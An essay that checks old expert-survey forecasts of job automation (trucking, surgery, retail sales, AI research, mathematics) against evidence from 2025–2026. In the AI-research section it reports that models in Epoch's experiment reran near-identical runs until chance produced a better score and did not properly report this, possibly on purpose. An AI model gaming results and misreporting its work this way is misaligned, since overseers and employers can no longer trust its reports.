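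One outcome can't refute a 50% forecast. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Comparing forecasters is more informative, but if truck driving is still not automatable at the end of 2026, that will be only weak evidence for a sceptic over the median respondent. A sceptic who gave automation a 10% chance gave this outcome 90%, and the median respondent gave it 50%, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. 2036 will be a harder test, because the median respondent who named years put the chance of automation at 90% by then.

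Nobody has officially resolved these questions, and AI Impacts named no judge or benchmark. The test is whether machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, which can't be determined by counting driverless trucks. Caution or regulation may keep a fleet small even if the machines are capable enough, and a large fleet may still depend on staff for the parts of the job that the machines can't do.

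### Truck drivers

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar. The truck is just as capable with an observer who never touches the controls, but paying the observer removes most of the saving from automation. The first driverless runs were also limited to daytime and good weather. Aurora added night driving that summer and made rain and heavy wind its next goal. It can do little testing in snow and ice on Texas routes, and a driver in Minnesota has to handle both every winter.

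The service has grown since then. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 autonomous miles and the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 vehicles. Aurora launched a second generation of trucks in July, and its manufacturing partner Roush aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). Volvo and its partners have also started a service in Texas. But driverless trucks on public roads were "still a rarity" in October (Herger, *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, 2026).

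The best evidence on cost comes from Aurora's second-quarter results, summarised by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*. If Aurora meets its target, carriers that own their trucks will pay at least $0.85 a mile for the automated driver. The American Transportation Research Institute estimates that American carriers paid human drivers about $1 a mile in wages and benefits in 2024. That would make the automated driver slightly cheaper, although the carrier still needs people to handle the truck at either end of the highway.

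Aurora has yet to show that it can make money at its target prices, though. It lost $270 million in the quarter on revenue of $2 million, but much of the spending went on development, which arguably shouldn't count against the cost of driving one more mile. It plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, bringing in about $80 million a year from a full haulage service priced at $2 a mile or more. That works out at up to 200,000 miles per truck, or nearly 550 miles every day of the year. A human long-haul driver covers roughly half as much, and much of the economic case depends on the truck not having to stop while a driver sleeps.

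Showing that the machine drives *better* than people is harder. Large American trucks have roughly one fatal crash per 60 million miles, and Aurora's 440,000 miles are less than 1% of that distance. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 180 million miles without a fatal crash. Two hundred trucks each running 200,000 miles a year would take four and a half years to drive that far. Minor crashes are more common and give an earlier indication, but even if the trucks are already safer than people, nobody could prove it from deaths alone before the 2030s.

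FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Kodiak, a competitor, is putting highway driving first, but truck drivers also work on city streets and in crowded loading yards. They inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with breakdowns too. On a strict reading, truck driving is therefore not fully automatable in 2026, though the 2016 forecast looks only a little early if the job is taken to mean long-distance highway driving.

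The law affects where the trucks run, regardless of what they can do. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

### Surgeons

The strongest demonstrations of autonomous surgery from 2025 and earlier involved animals or animal tissue. In 2022 a team led by Johns Hopkins University used a robot to sew together two ends of intestine in four living pigs. *SRT-H*, published by another Johns Hopkins team in July 2025, describes a robot that learned from videos of surgeons at work. One part of its software chose the next step and put it into words, and another turned the words into movements. The robot completed one phase of a gallbladder removal on all eight organs tested, which came from dead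 pigs, without a human taking over. The phase had 17 steps, including clipping and cutting a duct and an artery.

Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a research robot, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Surgeons injure the bile duct in well under 1% of gallbladder removals. A robot would need about 300 flawless operations in a row to show that its failure rate is below 1%. The robot also operated on dead organs, which don't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

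Clipping and cutting are also only part of one operation. The surgeon has to decide whether to operate, get access to the organ, notice unusual anatomy and change the plan when something goes wrong. Language models may already help with some of those decisions, but under the survey's definition machines have to do everything. The 2022 respondents gave surgeons about a 50% chance of being automatable within 50 years, and these experiments give no good reason to think that is too high or too low.

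### Retail salespeople

Machines could sell quite well over the telephone before the 2022 survey. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. When customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

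That drop matters because the definition of full automation excludes advantages that come from being human. If customers hung up only because they prefer people, the machine had already matched good salespeople at this narrow task. But the calls were tightly structured and concerned a single offer, so they were much easier than helping someone who walks into a shop without knowing what they want.

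Running a shop has proved harder. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* reports that the model found suppliers and answered customers, but also sold goods below cost, let people talk it into discounts and lost money. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, mostly made a profit. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the early mistakes are weak evidence of what AI can do in December 2026.

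People still had to stock the shelves. A salesperson in a clothes shop also fetches sizes, tidies displays, clears fitting rooms and watches for theft. A cheap robot would have to do all of this around customers and their children. Online shops avoid this work by having no shop floor, so they replace the salesperson without doing the same job. The survey's wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as automating the occupation, and counting it could change the date by many years. The 2016 median forecast gave an even chance of automation by around the end of 2029. That could still prove right if the job is mainly conversation, but it is much less plausible if the job includes the physical work.

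### AI researchers

AI companies say their models already do useful research. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But an intern is far from a replacement for the whole profession, and OpenAI has an interest in praising its own product.

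Outside tests show weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the human technique's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous count, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much its method slowed training.

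Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither reported this properly. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still couldn't match it, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

The comparison was demanding because Epoch chose a published success, which most human researchers with the same budget would probably also have failed to match. It also covered only one task. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast". The misleading reports are a more serious problem, because an employer who has to check every result hasn't automated the researcher's job.

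Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November the best of six models, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%, but none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

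A model that scores 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the job, since the missing part may be what makes a report usable. But the leading score rose 17 points in about three weeks. If the two rounds were equally hard, it would be rash to assume that the remaining gap will take decades to close.

Informed people disagree about how soon AI research could be automated. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both forecasts are much earlier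 than those in the 2023 survey, which put the automation of AI researchers beyond 2050 and of all occupations at 2116. A new wave of the survey would be better evidence of how opinion has moved, since two commentators aren't a random sample of the field.

### How the survey did on mathematics

The forecasts for mathematics are easier to check, because some of the milestones have been reached. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top journals by 2045 and of solving a famous open problem by 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which he had found with Claude.

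There is no serious doubt that the Riemann proof is correct. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, after confirming that it proved the right statement and running it through several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The human contribution is harder to measure. Claude did not work alone: *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Alpöge spent months guiding it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Navier–Stokes proof set off its own dispute about who had done what. OpenAI's release of 377 results in October is better evidence of autonomy, because most of them came from a single prompt. But people still chose the problems,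 and the survey's full wording for the theorem-proving task requires a machine to come up with the theorems as well.

Some philosophers, including De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight and that one nobody understands isn't much of a proof. Human understanding does lag behind the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) says that the 265-page guide he wrote with AI help still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The objection has some force for the milestone about journals, since no referee can read 17 million lines, but little for the other milestone, which was about solving the problem.

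Respondents greatly overestimated how long machines would take to do advanced mathematics. An event with an even chance of happening within 27 years has about a 7% chance of happening within three on a simple exponential curve, and under 2% on a gamma curve with shape 2. One early result would be weak grounds for dismissing the survey. But machines have solved two Millennium Prize problems and produced hundreds of smaller results, and bad luck is a poor explanation for that many, even though they all stem from the same advances in AI.

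Their forecasts for other cognitive work could be too late for the same reason, but mathematics has an unusual advantage because a proof checker can quickly and easily show whether an argument works. A thousand failed attempts therefore matter little if one succeeds. Experiments in machine learning are slower and noisier, which is how the models in Epoch's test could present lucky results as progress, whether by mistake or deliberately.

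Physical work has almost none of this advantage. A truck has to arrive safely on every trip, and a surgical robot can't discard its failed attempts. Simulators help, but they leave out some of what goes wrong on real roads and in real patients. Mathematics came earlier than forecast, but respondents in 2016 probably expected automated trucks too soon. Moving every forecast 20 years earlier would therefore make the truck forecast worse.

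### Does the order still look right?

Respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable first, surgeons later and AI researchers last. Placing the first two before surgeons still looks reasonable. Driverless trucks already carry freight for paying customers, while the 2025 experiments in autonomous surgery did not go beyond animals.

The forecast that AI researchers would be the last of the four to be automated looks wrong. They do nearly all their work on computers, where the models have improved fastest. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the best models are "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That comparison leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which are large parts of the other three jobs. It would now be surprising if machines could replace surgeons before AI researchers,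 and AI researchers could even be the first of the four.

The forecast order could still hold if the last part of research to be automated, such as choosing worthwhile questions and recognising a false result, turns out to be much harder than the rest. Something similar happened with truck driving. Highway driving looked close to solved in the mid-2010s, but ten years later companies are still working on the rare situations that a human driver handles without much thought.
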